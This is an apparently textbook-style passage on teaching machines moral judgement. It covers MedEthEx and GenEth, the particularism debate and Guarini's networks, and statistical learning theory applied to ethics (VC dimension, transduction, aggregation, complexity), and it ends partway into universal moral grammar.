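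In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs. Trying again to change his mind scores +2 for avoiding harm, +2 for doing good and −1 for autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The ethicists consider accepting right because the decision is fully the patient's own. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives −4, −4 and +3. The table gives the corresponding figures for all four training cases.

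| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, religious belief | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Drug for minor symptoms, false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that adds a few months, denial of the cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

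MedEthEx learns by *inductive logic programming*, which searches for logical rules that cover every positive example of a relation and no negative ones. Here the relation is "this action is better than that one". The four rows are the positive examples, and swapping the two actions in each row reverses all the signs and gives four negative examples.

Learning from the chemotherapy case (+2, +2, −2) starts with a clause that sets no conditions, so any action counts as better than any other. This clause covers the case, but it also covers all four negative examples, which are (+4, +4, −3), (0, +2, −2), (−2, −2, +2) and (0, −4, +2). Requiring a difference of at least 1 in avoiding harm removes every negative example except (+4, +4, −3), which would have the doctor keep pressing the religious patient. Also requiring a difference of at least −2 in autonomy removes that one. The chemotherapy case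 meets both conditions, so the clause is complete.

Each of the other cases yields a clause in a similar way. Under the finished rule, one action is better than another if the differences meet at least one of these conditions:

- autonomy at least 3
- avoiding harm at least −1, doing good at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- avoiding harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- doing good at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

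In words, the doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a major benefit. Otherwise the doctor should accept it.

The dilemma has 18 possible cases, because there are three levels of harm, three levels of benefit, and decisions that are or are not fully autonomous. The rule learned from four of these and also gave the answers that the ethicists considered correct in the other 14. Four verdicts leave 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways to decide the rest, but the rule's clauses can only set minimum scores, which builds in the assumption that doing better by a duty never counts against an action. Given that assumption, 12 of the 14 answers follow from the training cases. For instance, if a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will lead to death, she should also accept one that will lead to anything less serious,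 which settles eight cases.

In the two remaining cases, the decision is not fully autonomous, and accepting it would allow slight or severe harm but lose no benefit. The program chose "try again" for both because it preferred clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. A rule of the same form with "accept" in both cases would have matched the training data equally well. Anderson and colleagues took the learned rule as support for Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help, since slight harm alone is enough for the doctor to try again but a slight loss of benefit is not. But the training data did not settle the verdict on slight harm alone, so the support for Ross comes from the ethicists' agreement with the program's answer.

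Most of the moral difficulty also lies in scoring the case, before the program runs. Someone who saw the religious patient's belief as an irrational fear would score his decision as less than fully autonomous, and under the same rule the doctor should then try again.

### GenEth

In MedEthEx, people chose the duties and the scales beforehand. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson's later program, GenEth, starts without either and builds both in dialogue with an ethicist.

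One of their examples concerns a machine that reminds patients to take their medicine and must decide whether to notify a supervisor when a patient refuses. The ethicist first enters a case in which missing the dose will cause harm, and marks "notify" as right. The program infers a duty to minimise harm. The ethicist then enters a case in which the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and marks "do not notify" as right. Nothing entered so far favours that action, so the program prompts the ethicist for a consideration that does, and the ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

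The ethicist then enters a case with a large benefit, where "notify" is right. On the existing scale, it scores the same as the case with the small benefit but has the opposite verdict. The program reports a contradiction, and the ethicist removes it by widening the scale for benefit. A case in which the patient does not respond at all causes another contradiction, so the ethicist adds a duty to maintain interaction. The machine should now notify the supervisor if there is harm to prevent, if the patient does not respond, or if a large benefit is at stake.

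Adding a feature or a finer scale to remove a contradiction makes explicit the distinctions that an ethicist uses but has not stated. But such additions can remove any contradiction, so they risk what Powers calls moral overfitting. Only verdicts on other cases can show whether the additions were good.

The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains and compared their answers with those that followed from GenEth's principles. The ethicists' answers matched in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Without her, agreement was 95 of 112, or 85%, and the lowest individual score was 75%. About 60% of the questions came from cases used in training, so the test is better evidence of whether other ethicists share the project's verdicts than of how well the principles extend to new cases.

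### Can anyone learn right from wrong without principles?

Both programs assume that a feature always counts in the same direction. The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of moral particularism, denies this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines particularism as the view that moral principles in no way determine the moral status of an action. On this view, the action's relevant features, in their particular context, determine its moral status.

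Ross had already rejected exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy also rejects principles about what counts for or against an act. The fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may not, and it may even count in favour because bluffing makes the game more fun. Dancy calls this dependence on context the holism of reasons. If he is right, no fixed table of duties and minimum scores can be correct in every situation.

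Generalists, who believe that morality rests on principles, reply that a reason's effect can vary with context in a regular way. "Lying counts against an act unless everyone has agreed to a game that allows it" is a principle, although lying has no constant effect under it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Dancy's side answers that any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That claim needs a separate argument, because holism shows that a simple list of pluses and minuses is inadequate but doesn't show that there are no rules.

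Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be some. They begin with the way descriptive information changes our verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong, learn that this saved a life and think it right, then learn that many more people died as a result and think it wrong again. Their argument runs as follows:

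1. Two situations that are the same in every descriptive respect must be the same morally.
2. So in principle there is a list, perhaps an infinite one, of all the descriptions that make an act right.
3. We learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples, yet we can apply it to new cases.
4. We could not do this unless the descriptions on the list had something in common that we can pick up.
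5. A statement of what they have in common is a moral principle.

Dancy had replied to this line of thought in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He accepts that we learn moral concepts from examples but denies that the examples must share a feature. We learn the word "bird" from typical properties such as flying and having feathers, then apply it to penguins, which have enough of these properties though they can't fly. "Right" could work the same way. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral rules. The philosopher Gilbert Harman later defended judgement without principles by appealing to statistical learning theory.

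The penguin example answers the demand for one common feature, but having enough of the typical properties is still a pattern that someone could in theory write down. The dispute therefore depends on what counts as a principle. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), the philosopher Marcello Guarini proposes a useful test, which is whether a standard is *surveyable*, or short enough for people to reason with consciously. A pattern that would fill a thousand encyclopaedia volumes might satisfy Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but nobody could use it to decide or justify anything, so Dancy would lose very little by admitting it exists. Guarini grants that the Andersons' method yields a surveyable principle, though for a very limited domain.

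### Guarini's neural networks

Guarini also tested Dancy's suggestion about neural networks. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini trained a small network on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. In each case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die. A case may include one of six motives, such as revenge, and one or more of eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The network receives each case phrase by phrase, and 24 internal units combine each new phrase with a record of the earlier ones. An output near 1 means "permissible" and one near −1 means "impermissible".

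Some of the cases resemble one invented by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. Thomson thought that you may disconnect yourself, and argued that abortion after rape is similar enough to be permissible too. Guarini's training set had four cases of letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, labelled permissible, and four of killing someone for the same reason, labelled impermissible. The test set had 33 of each kind, and the network classified all 66 in line with the training cases.

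No one had given the network a rule about killing, so the result so far fits Dancy's suggestion. Guarini then looked for rules inside the network. When he entered only "Jack kills Jill", the output was "impermissible". When he replaced the verb with a meaningless signal and added that Jill gained freedom from an imposed burden, the output was "permissible". This showed that killing on its own counted against an act, and that gaining freedom from a burden on its own counted in its favour.

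A strong holist could reply that the two features lose their separate effects when they occur together. To check this, Guarini treated each case as a point in a 24-dimensional space, with the values of the 24 internal units as its coordinates, and looked for the direction in which the points were most spread out. Along that direction, permissible cases lay towards one end and impermissible cases towards the other. Adding killing, revenge or the suffering of many innocents generally moved a case towards the impermissible end. Adding self-defence, escape from a burden or relief from extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible end.

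Guarini concluded that the network is best understood as containing *contributory standards*, which fix the direction in which a feature counts but let its weight vary. He found an example of varying weight in a case of killing to escape a burden. The network's final output was "impermissible", but the case lay closer to the permissible cases by a measure of distance that allows for the shape of each cluster. He suggested something similar may happen when people who condemn abortion after rape still feel the force of Thomson's comparison.

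This is good evidence that the network does not treat each combination of features as an indivisible whole. It is weaker evidence against Dancy, because a network can learn that a feature counts for an action in one case and against it in another only if its training cases include such a change. Cases limited to two people, two actions and a few motives and consequences allow few such changes. The result also does not show how people judge, because a person and a network, like Quine's Danish boys, could agree on every case while following different rules.

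Guarini does not think that a classifier of this kind can fully account for moral judgement. People sometimes decide that an earlier verdict was a mistake, often by comparing two similar cases and asking what could justify treating them differently. A network that only matches its training labels has no way to check whether they are right, and he argues that people need explicit principles to question their own verdicts.

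### Readable rules and chosen features

A doctor who doubts MedEthEx's advice can find the clause that produced it, trace that clause to the chemotherapy patient or the man with the facial growth, and argue about that case. Guarini's network would give her only a number between −1 and 1. Explaining that number took a statistical analysis, and the result can still be interpreted in different ways.

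But the Andersons' rule is readable because people had already reduced each case to a few scores. If refusing treatment would leave the patient's small child an orphan, MedEthEx cannot take the child into account, because every duty on its list concerns only the patient. GenEth could add a duty to the child, but only after an ethicist noticed it was missing.

Guarini's network did not need a list of duties, but it too depended on descriptions that a person had prepared. One of its input phrases was "freedom from an imposed burden", and people who argue about abortion disagree partly about whether a pregnancy is an imposed burden. None of these programs could read an account of a case and work out which facts mattered.

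## Statistical learning theory applied to moral judgement, from 2005

### Error on the data and error on new cases

MedEthEx extended four verdicts to 14 further cases, and Guarini's network extended 59 to 267. When such an extension is justified, and how many judged cases it needs, are partly mathematical questions. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out much of the answer in the Soviet Union in the 1960s and 1970s. According to Shafer's *Comments on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), their statistical learning theory became popular among computer scientists only in the 1990s, partly through Vapnik's books in English. The philosopher Gilbert Harman brought the theory into ethics in 2005.

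The theory describes each case by its features, x, and the verdict people give on it, y. It assumes that cases turn up at random from a fixed probability distribution, D, which nobody knows. D covers both how often each kind of act comes up and how often people give each verdict on it. If h is a rule that turns a description into a verdict, its *expected error* is

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y],

the chance that it disagrees with the verdict on a new case from D. Nobody can calculate this without knowing D. A researcher can calculate only the error on the data, which is the share of the judged cases where the rule and the verdict differ.

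Even the best possible rule may have a sizeable expected error. If 70% of people call a certain white lie acceptable and 30% call it wrong, a rule that gives a single answer will fail to match the judgements of at least 30% of them.

The researcher chooses a rule from a set of candidates, the hypothesis class H. The simplest method is to take the rule with the lowest error on the data. Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni call this method enumerative induction in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), a summary of their book.

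### Why learning needs a bias

If H contains every possible rule, the method fails completely. For each rule that fits the data and condemns an act whose description nobody has judged, there is another that permits the act and agrees with the first rule on everything else. For example, of the four rules that fitted the cases of punches and late library books, two condemned the accidental collision and two permitted it.

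A learner therefore has to exclude some rules beforehand, or at least prefer some to others. This is its inductive bias. In MedEthEx, the bias was the restriction to clauses that set minimum scores. The data cannot supply the bias, because the bias is needed to choose between rules that fit the data equally well.

A bias can also rule out the truth. Suppose a learner may use only weighted sums, in which each feature has a fixed weight. Consider a surgeon and a patient:

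| | Patient has agreed to the operation | Patient has refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon operates | acceptable | wrong |
| Surgeon walks away | wrong | acceptable |

No weights reproduce this table, because operating must count for the surgeon in one column and against the surgeon in the other. Someone who chooses weighted sums has rejected Dancy's holism of reasons before seeing any cases. Adding a feature for "the surgeon did what the patient decided" would solve the problem, but a person has to think of that feature.

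### VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to measure how flexible a class of rules is, now called the VC dimension. A class *shatters* a group of cases if, however someone labels them, at least one rule in the class matches all the labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group the class shatters.

A first example is the class of rules that condemn any act whose harm exceeds some threshold. Its VC dimension is 1 because the right threshold can give either verdict on a single act, but no threshold condemns the milder of two acts and permits the worse one.

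If each act is described by two numbers, such as harm and benefit, it can be drawn as a point on a plane. Each rule is then a straight line with "wrong" on one side and "acceptable" on the other. Three points that form a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and lines can produce all of them, either by leaving the three points on one side or by cutting off one corner. For any four points, some labelling is impossible. If the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other, as happened with the surgeon. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three. Lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3, and weighted sums of n features have a VC dimension of n + 1.

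Counting a rule's adjustable numbers, as in the comparison of the line and the cubic curve, is a less reliable measure than VC dimension. The waves y = a sin(bx) have two adjustable numbers, as straight lines do, but they can oscillate fast enough to pass close to almost any set of points, and their VC dimension is infinite. Strevens (2009), in *Remarks on Harman and Kulkarni's "Reliable Reasoning"*, accepts this example as a good reason to prefer VC dimension for measuring how easily a theory can accommodate data.

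The main theorem concerns the rule ĥ that fits the data best. If H has a finite VC dimension, then for any ε and δ above zero there is a number of cases m such that

Pr[err(ĥ) ≤ min err(h) + ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the minimum is over all the rules in H. In words, with enough judged cases it is very probable that the rule that fits them best is nearly the best in its class on new cases too. Here ε is the extra error one will put up with, and δ is the risk of having drawn a misleading sample. The number m depends on ε, δ and the VC dimension but not on D, so a researcher can calculate it without knowing anything about which cases are common. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such number exists.

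The guarantee compares ĥ only with the other rules in H, and all of them may be bad. Vapnik's remedy is *structural risk minimisation*. The researcher orders classes of rules by increasing VC dimension, adds a penalty for flexibility to each rule's error on the data, and chooses the rule with the lowest total. For a simplified example, let the penalty be √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension, and suppose the error on the data stays the same as m grows.

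| Class | d | Error on the data | Total with 500 cases | Total with 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions | 5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Many exceptions | 50 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.08 |

Powers gave no limit on how complicated a moral model may become. For someone who wants only to predict verdicts, this method gives one, and the limit rises with the amount of data. With 500 cases the method selects the simpler class of models, while 50,000 cases are enough to justify including the exceptions.

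Statistical learning theory is a poor guide to the rules people follow. In their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, Kelly and Mayo-Wilson point out that the method will often select a rule known to be false. Even a researcher who knows that the true curve is a polynomial of high degree should use a lower degree when data are scarce, because estimating the extra terms would add more error than including them removed. Similarly, a model fitted to 500 verdicts may predict better if it leaves out an exception that the judges really make.

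### How many judged cases are enough

For a finite class there is a simple formula, provided that some rule in the class matches people's verdicts perfectly. Call a rule bad if its expected error is above ε. The chance that a bad rule matches one random case is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it matches m independent cases is less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, where |H| is the number of rules in the class, so the chance that any of them survives is less than |H| × e^(−εm). Keeping this at or below δ requires

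m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

In an example where acts have ten yes-or-no features and ε and δ are both 0.05, the researcher wants to be 95% sure of finding a rule that judges 95% of new cases correctly.

One possible class contains only conjunctions, such as "an act is wrong if someone is hurt and did not consent". For each of the ten features, a conjunction can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules. Another class contains every possible way of assigning verdicts to the 1,024 possible descriptions.

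| Class | Number of rules | Its natural logarithm | Judged cases that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 3¹⁰ | 10.99 | 280 |
| All rules | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 709.78 | 14,256 |

The first figure is encouraging, since one person could judge 280 cases in an afternoon. The second is larger than the number of different cases that exist. The formula gives a sufficient number, not the smallest one, but a more exact calculation barely helps. If all descriptions are equally common, seeing 95% of them takes a little over 3,000 random draws on average, because many draws are repeats. By then the learner has seen nearly every case and has not had to generalise.

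The 280 cases are enough only if the judges' rule is a conjunction and they apply it without mistakes. When no rule fits perfectly, a standard bound requires about 2,935 cases to keep every conjunction's error on the data within 0.05 of its expected error. If the judges condemn an act that has *either* of two features, no conjunction matches their judgements, so collecting more data will not produce a match.

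The guarantee also covers the prediction question only on average, so a small expected error can hide a large mistake. If poisonings by post make up 1% of the cases that come up, a rule that permits all of them can still be right 99% of the time.

### A plane or the nearest cases

All these calculations assume that the learner is limited to a class of rules. Another approach is to keep the judged cases and compare each new case with the most similar ones.

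Suppose people rate how good various economic policies are, and each policy has two features, the total wellbeing it produces, T, and the inequality in wellbeing, I. If goodness rises steadily with T and falls steadily with I, the ratings lie close to a plane, for example

G = 2T − I.

Anyone can state and dispute this principle, which is that one unit of wellbeing makes up for two units of inequality. For a new policy with T = 8 and I = 7, it predicts a rating of 9. But suppose people rated the two most similar policies on file 0, because they found that much inequality intolerable whatever the total. Averaging those two ratings gives 0, which is probably closer to how people will rate the new policy. A plane can't fit such a change in ratings because its slope is the same everywhere.

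Averaging the nearest neighbours works less well than fitting a plane when single verdicts are unreliable. If one neighbour is mistakenly rated 8 instead of 0, the average rises to 4, whereas one mistake among hundreds of cases would hardly change a fitted plane. Someone who distrusts intuitions about particular cases, as Robin Hanson does, therefore has a reason to fit a plane. Someone with a great many cases and no idea what form the principle takes would do better with nearest neighbours. Certain versions of that method approach the best possible rule as data accumulate, whatever the distribution D is, though Harman and Kulkarni add that nobody can say in advance how much data this will take. Ten features with ten levels each give ten billion combinations, so most new cases will have no close neighbours.

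Judging a case by its nearest neighbours also involves bias. Someone must first decide whether a unit of inequality counts as much as a unit of wellbeing, and that decision affects which cases are nearest.

Strevens imagines a science that relies entirely on nearest neighbours. It would have no laws or causal models, only an enormous and growing data bank. An ethics of this kind might predict verdicts very well, but a person who asked why an act was wrong would get only a list of similar acts.

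### Harman on transduction

In *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005), Harman asks whether someone can reasonably accept a moral verdict on a particular case without first accepting a general, exceptionless principle that supports it. He allows that the principle might be tacit or impossible to put into words. His question is about what a person may reasonably believe, whereas Dancy's particularism concerns what makes acts right or wrong. Harman answers his question using a method Vapnik called *transduction*.

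An ordinary learner uses the judged cases to choose a rule, then applies that rule to any new case. A transductive learner also uses the descriptions of the particular new cases it must judge, which can be informative even without their verdicts.

In an invented example, the only feature is the number of hours someone lost because of a broken promise. People have judged two cases, calling a loss of 2 hours acceptable and a loss of 8 hours wrong. An ordinary learner might put the boundary halfway, at 5 hours, and would then classify a loss of 5.5 hours as wrong.

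Suppose the cases still to be judged are losses of 3, 4, 5.5 and 7.5 hours. The widest gap among all six cases is then between 5.5 and 7.5. A transductive learner that puts the boundary in the widest gap would classify the loss of 5.5 hours as acceptable. If the cases to be judged were instead 5.5, 6.5 and 7 hours, the widest gap would be between 2 and 5.5, and the learner would classify the same act as unacceptable.

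This can work better than learning a rule for two reasons. First, deciding specific cases is easier than finding a general rule, and Vapnik advised against solving a general problem as a step towards a more specific one. There are infinitely many possible boundaries between 2 and 8 hours, but a boundary can divide the four waiting cases in only five ways. Second, cases of different kinds often form separate clusters, and unjudged cases help to show where the clusters are. In 1999 the computer scientist Thorsten Joachims tested transduction on sorting texts by topic and found that on some tasks it needed only a twentieth as many labelled examples as ordinary methods.

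Harman concludes that it can be reasonable to infer a verdict, including a moral one, directly, without first inferring a general principle. A person who does this is not being careless if it is the most reliable method available.

The argument depends on the clusters. Texts about football and texts about finance use different words, so a gap between clusters of texts is a good sign that the topic has changed. It is less obvious that a gap between broken promises marks a change from acceptable to wrong. It is also odd for one person's guilt to depend on which other promises people happened to break that week. A defender can fairly reply that the other cases are evidence about where the line falls and do not move it. But this assumes that there is a line to find, which Dancy would not grant.

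Thagard (2009) doubts that the idea is new. In *Inference to the Best Inductive Practices* he quotes Bertrand Russell on the inference that Socrates is mortal. Russell argued that the deaths of other men support this conclusion directly, and make it more probable than the claim that all men are mortal. By the same reasoning, it is safer to conclude that this lie is wrong than that all lies are. Thagard adds that psychologists already have theories in which people reason from case to case without a rule, including theories of analogy, of concepts stored as collections of examples, and of neural networks.

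Harman and Kulkarni answered in their *Response to Shafer, Thagard, Strevens, and Hanson* (2009) that these examples do involve rules. A trained neural network gives a fixed verdict for each description, and so does the method of nearest neighbours once its data are fixed. Each therefore amounts to a rule, even if nobody could write it down. By this standard Guarini's network had a rule, and Dancy was mistaken to suggest that such networks show how to judge without one. Only transduction does so, because its verdict on a case can change with the other cases being judged alongside it.

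Harman left it to psychologists to find out whether people reason in this way, and expected the question to be difficult. Harman and Kulkarni suggest that transduction might explain some behaviour that psychologists have interpreted as inconsistent. A person who excused the loss of 5.5 hours one week and condemned it the next would look confused, but might be responding sensibly to the other cases presented each time. An experiment could test this by giving people the same judged cases and varying only the unjudged ones. Thagard knew of no evidence that people can use new cases in this way when they learn concepts.

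### Reliability or equilibrium

Harman and Kulkarni also used the theory against reflective equilibrium. They accepted that people reason in this way but considered the results fragile and unreliable. An experiment published in 1999 by the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the legal scholar Dan Simon illustrates the worry. Students rated a number of arguments separately, then decided a complicated legal case in which the arguments conflicted, then rated them again. Their ratings had shifted towards their verdict, which made their opinions coherent. Their memories of their original views had shifted too, and they were unaware of having changed their minds.

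Harman and Kulkarni propose asking instead how often a method leads to correct conclusions. They add that nobody could be comfortable in equilibrium while believing their own way of reasoning was unreliable.

Thagard shares their distrust of reflective equilibrium but thinks reliability is too narrow a goal. He wants people to list the available practices, decide what they are for, and adopt those that best serve these goals, as cardiologists might compare surgery, stents and drugs for patients with blocked arteries. For inference, he argues, the goals include understanding and practical importance as well as truth. Someone who has seen many drunks can correctly classify a staggering man as drunk, but needs a generalisation about alcohol and muscle control to explain why he staggers.

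In ethics this objection has some force. A doctor who follows a reliable model has the right answer, if there is one, but cannot tell the patient why it is right. Harman and Kulkarni replied that they had never offered a complete theory of induction, and that a researcher who wants understanding can choose a hypothesis class of rules that provide it. The cognitive scientist Stephen Hanson made the related point that many of the newer methods predict well without uncovering hidden principles. Harman and Kulkarni agreed that it is an open question when to look for principles and when to settle for good predictions.

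Strevens questions whether a low VC dimension is the kind of simplicity that makes a theory explanatory. Newton's theory of gravity explains a vast range of motions with a few laws, yet it can accommodate many awkward observations if astronomers assume there are unseen bodies. They explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus this way and discovered Neptune, but when they did the same for Mercury, they predicted a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist. Utilitarianism similarly has one principle, but its defenders can reconcile it with many ordinary verdicts by assuming long-term effects that nobody has measured. Measuring the theory's flexibility would require deciding how freely its defenders may assume such effects.

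### One rule from many people

Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents' Judgments*, extended the theory from verdicts that could all have come from one person to verdicts from people who disagree. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for guarantees with an ε and a δ. They assume that one rule is correct and that each person judges by a distorted copy of it, drawn at random and independently of everyone else's. The task is to recover the correct rule from the verdicts.

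In Zhang and Conitzer's example, three people each answer three questions, and the learner looks for a conjunction of features. The features are abstract, and the moral reading here is added for illustration.

| | Alice | Bob | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental harm | wrong | acceptable | acceptable |
| Accidental harm through a broken promise | wrong | wrong | not asked |
| Intended harm | wrong | not asked | wrong |
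| Broken promise, no harm | not asked | acceptable | acceptable |

Each person is consistent. Alice condemns all harm, Bob condemns harm that comes with a broken promise, and Charlie condemns intended acts. One way to combine their judgements is to choose the rule that conflicts with the fewest answers. That rule is Alice's, which conflicts with two of the nine. Another way is to take the majority verdict in each row and then look for a rule that fits those verdicts. Four rules tie, each conflicting with one majority verdict. Alice's is among them, although it condemns accidental harm and most of the people asked about accidental harm did not condemn it.

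One of their theorems states when the method of fewest conflicts will succeed. Define the distance between two rules as the share of cases on which they differ. The theorem requires that people's rules are closer on average to the correct rule than to any other, by a margin of at least α. Then a number of people proportional to

ln(|H|/δ) / α²

is enough to recover the correct rule with probability 1 − δ, even if each of them judges only one case. With 100 candidate rules, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give about 16,200 people.

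The margin α cannot exceed the distance between the two most similar rules. If two of the candidates differ on only 1% of cases, α is at most 0.01, and the same calculation gives a sample of over 1.6 million people. Because random questions require so many people to tell similar rules apart, Zhang and Conitzer suggest extending the theory to cases where researchers choose their questions, although data gathered to distinguish one set of rules may be of little use for another.

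They also show that asking a few people more questions cannot replace asking more people. In a model where each rule is a list of positive and negative weights and people have some of the signs wrong, the researcher needs a minimum number of people even when everybody's rule is known exactly. Further questions reveal a person's mistakes more precisely but do not correct them.

Independence is a strong assumption for moral opinions. Zhang and Conitzer mention an extreme case in which everyone has the same distorted copy of the correct rule, so people's rules are closer to some incorrect rule than to the correct one. The condition then fails, and the method recovers the shared mistake. They take no position on whether a correct moral rule exists, and allow that it may be just a useful fiction for the analysis. If so, the theorem describes how to find the centre of a population's opinions.

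A newer result concerns a smaller and more interpretable class. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), Kanad Pardeshi, Itai Shapira, Ariel Procaccia and Aarti Singh ask whether one can work out a policymaker's principle from past decisions. They assume that the policymaker ranks policies by a power mean of the utilities u₁ to uₙ of the people affected. When everyone counts equally this is

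M = ((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where p expresses the attitude to inequality. At p = 1 the policymaker cares only about the average, and as p falls the worst off count for more.

Suppose one policy gives two people 4 units each and another gives them 9 and 1. The averages are 4 and 5, so a utilitarian chooses the unequal policy. At p = ½ the two policies tie, because ((√9 + √1) / 2)² = 4. A policymaker who chooses equal shares therefore has a p of at most ½, and further choices narrow the range. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of decisions needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the quantities involved, even if some of the information is noisy. Here a learner recovers something a person could recognise as a principle, because the researchers assumed that the policymaker has a principle of this form and that utilities can be measured and compared, which Robbins denied.

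### Finding the rule takes time

The sample-size theorems give the number of judgements needed to learn a rule, but not the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how much computation various ethical theories require. He introduces the subject with the example of a salad bar. If each ingredient had a fixed value, anyone could make the best salad by going down the line once and taking whatever tastes good. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious and still be horrible together. Thirty ingredients allow 1,073,741,823 salads, and tasting them all at one per second would take 34 years. Choosing among acts whose effects depend on each other presents the same problem.

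Learning has a similar difficulty. Zhang and Conitzer cite a classic result about rules with three alternative sets of conditions, similar in form to the rule MedEthEx learned, which had four. Unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, no efficient method can always find a rule of this form that fits the data, even though a moderate number of cases would be enough to identify a good one. Searching a larger class of rules, where fitting is easier, avoids this problem but requires more cases and may produce a rule in a less natural form.

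Stenseke counts learning as a source of intractability, along with predicting consequences and applying general rules, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. His results mostly concern the worst case and the best possible answer, so an imperfect machine could still judge better than people do. People face the same limits, and he proposes that moral theories should take account of what an agent with limited time can work out.

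### When cases or labels change

All the guarantees for new cases assume that those cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson show how a policy can break this assumption. Nicotine stains on clothes are a good predictor of lung cancer, but if a government washed everyone's clothes, the prediction would fail and the cancers would remain. A moral model can fail in the same way. If a court condemned only harm by contact, because contact and intention had always gone together in its data, people who wanted to hurt someone would have a reason to do it without contact, for example by post.

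Opinions change too, and this changes D, which includes verdicts as well as acts. Shafer raised the general point, and Harman and Kulkarni reply that the basic theory works well enough when change is slow and that mathematicians have extended it to some processes that vary over time. This helps with gradual change, but not with a kind of act that nobody has judged before.

The remaining assumption concerns the labels. In the field's standard example, a machine reads handwritten postcodes. If it reads a 7 as a 1, it has made an error in the ordinary sense, because the writer knows which digit he meant. In a model of moral judgements, "error" means only disagreement with the label. The theorems do not depend on whether the labels are morally right, so they would apply equally to verdicts on marriage in Kant's Prussia.

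Shafer had also asked how the theory could help a juror. Harman and Kulkarni answered that the theory would first need examples of verdicts known to be correct, and wondered whether experienced judges could provide them. Relying on judges would then raise Rawls's problem of deciding who is competent.

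## How people learn moral rules: innate grammar or statistical inference

Children hear a limited number of moral verdicts and then judge acts that nobody has mentioned to them. Many different rules would fit the verdicts they hear, so something must lead them to prefer some rules to others. Some researchers think children are born with moral principles, while others think children infer moral rules with the same kind of statistical reasoning they use to learn what words mean.

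### The comparison with grammar

Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that describing people's sense of justice might be like describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. English speakers know that "a big red bus" sounds right and "a red big bus" sounds wrong, but few could say why. If moral judgement works the same way, the principles behind it may be quite different from the ones people cite in arguments.

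The legal scholar John Mikhail turned this remark into a theory called universal moral grammar, according to which all humans have an innate faculty for moral judgement, comparable to the one Chomsky proposed for language. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) list questions that the comparison raises, such as whether people with different moral grammars would find each other as incomprehensible as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. It seems they would not, since someone who eats pork can easily understand that a neighbour thinks it is forbidden.

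The first evidence came from three experiments in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* (Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke, 1998), in which 125 adults judged whether various acts were permissible. Men and women gave much the same verdicts, but their explanations differed widely, and they consistently failed to state principles that would produce those verdicts.

The best-known contrast is between diverting a runaway trolley and throwing a man in front of it. Mikhail's slides *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017) report a test with 40 people. Nearly all who judged the diversion called it permissible, while almost no one said throwing the man was permissible. One participant wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable."

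Mikhail's explanation is that people unconsciously divide an act into means, end and side effects, and work out the order in which these occur.

| | Diverting the trolley | Throwing the man |
|---|---|---|
| Means | throwing a switch, turning the trolley | seizing and throwing the man, making the trolley hit him |
| End | saving the five | saving the five |
| Side effects | the trolley hits a man, who dies | the man dies |

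Throwing the man into the trolley's path saves the five only once the trolley hits him, whereas diverting the trolley saves them before it hits anyone.

In *Universal moral grammar*, Mikhail (2007) derives people's verdicts on the trolley cases from two legal rules that he thinks people know without being aware of it. One prohibits intentional battery, which is harmful contact with someone who has not consented. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits an act that causes harm if the harm is neither the end nor the means, the good outweighs it, and no better option exists. Together they prohibit throwing the man and permit turning the trolley.

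### Competence and performance

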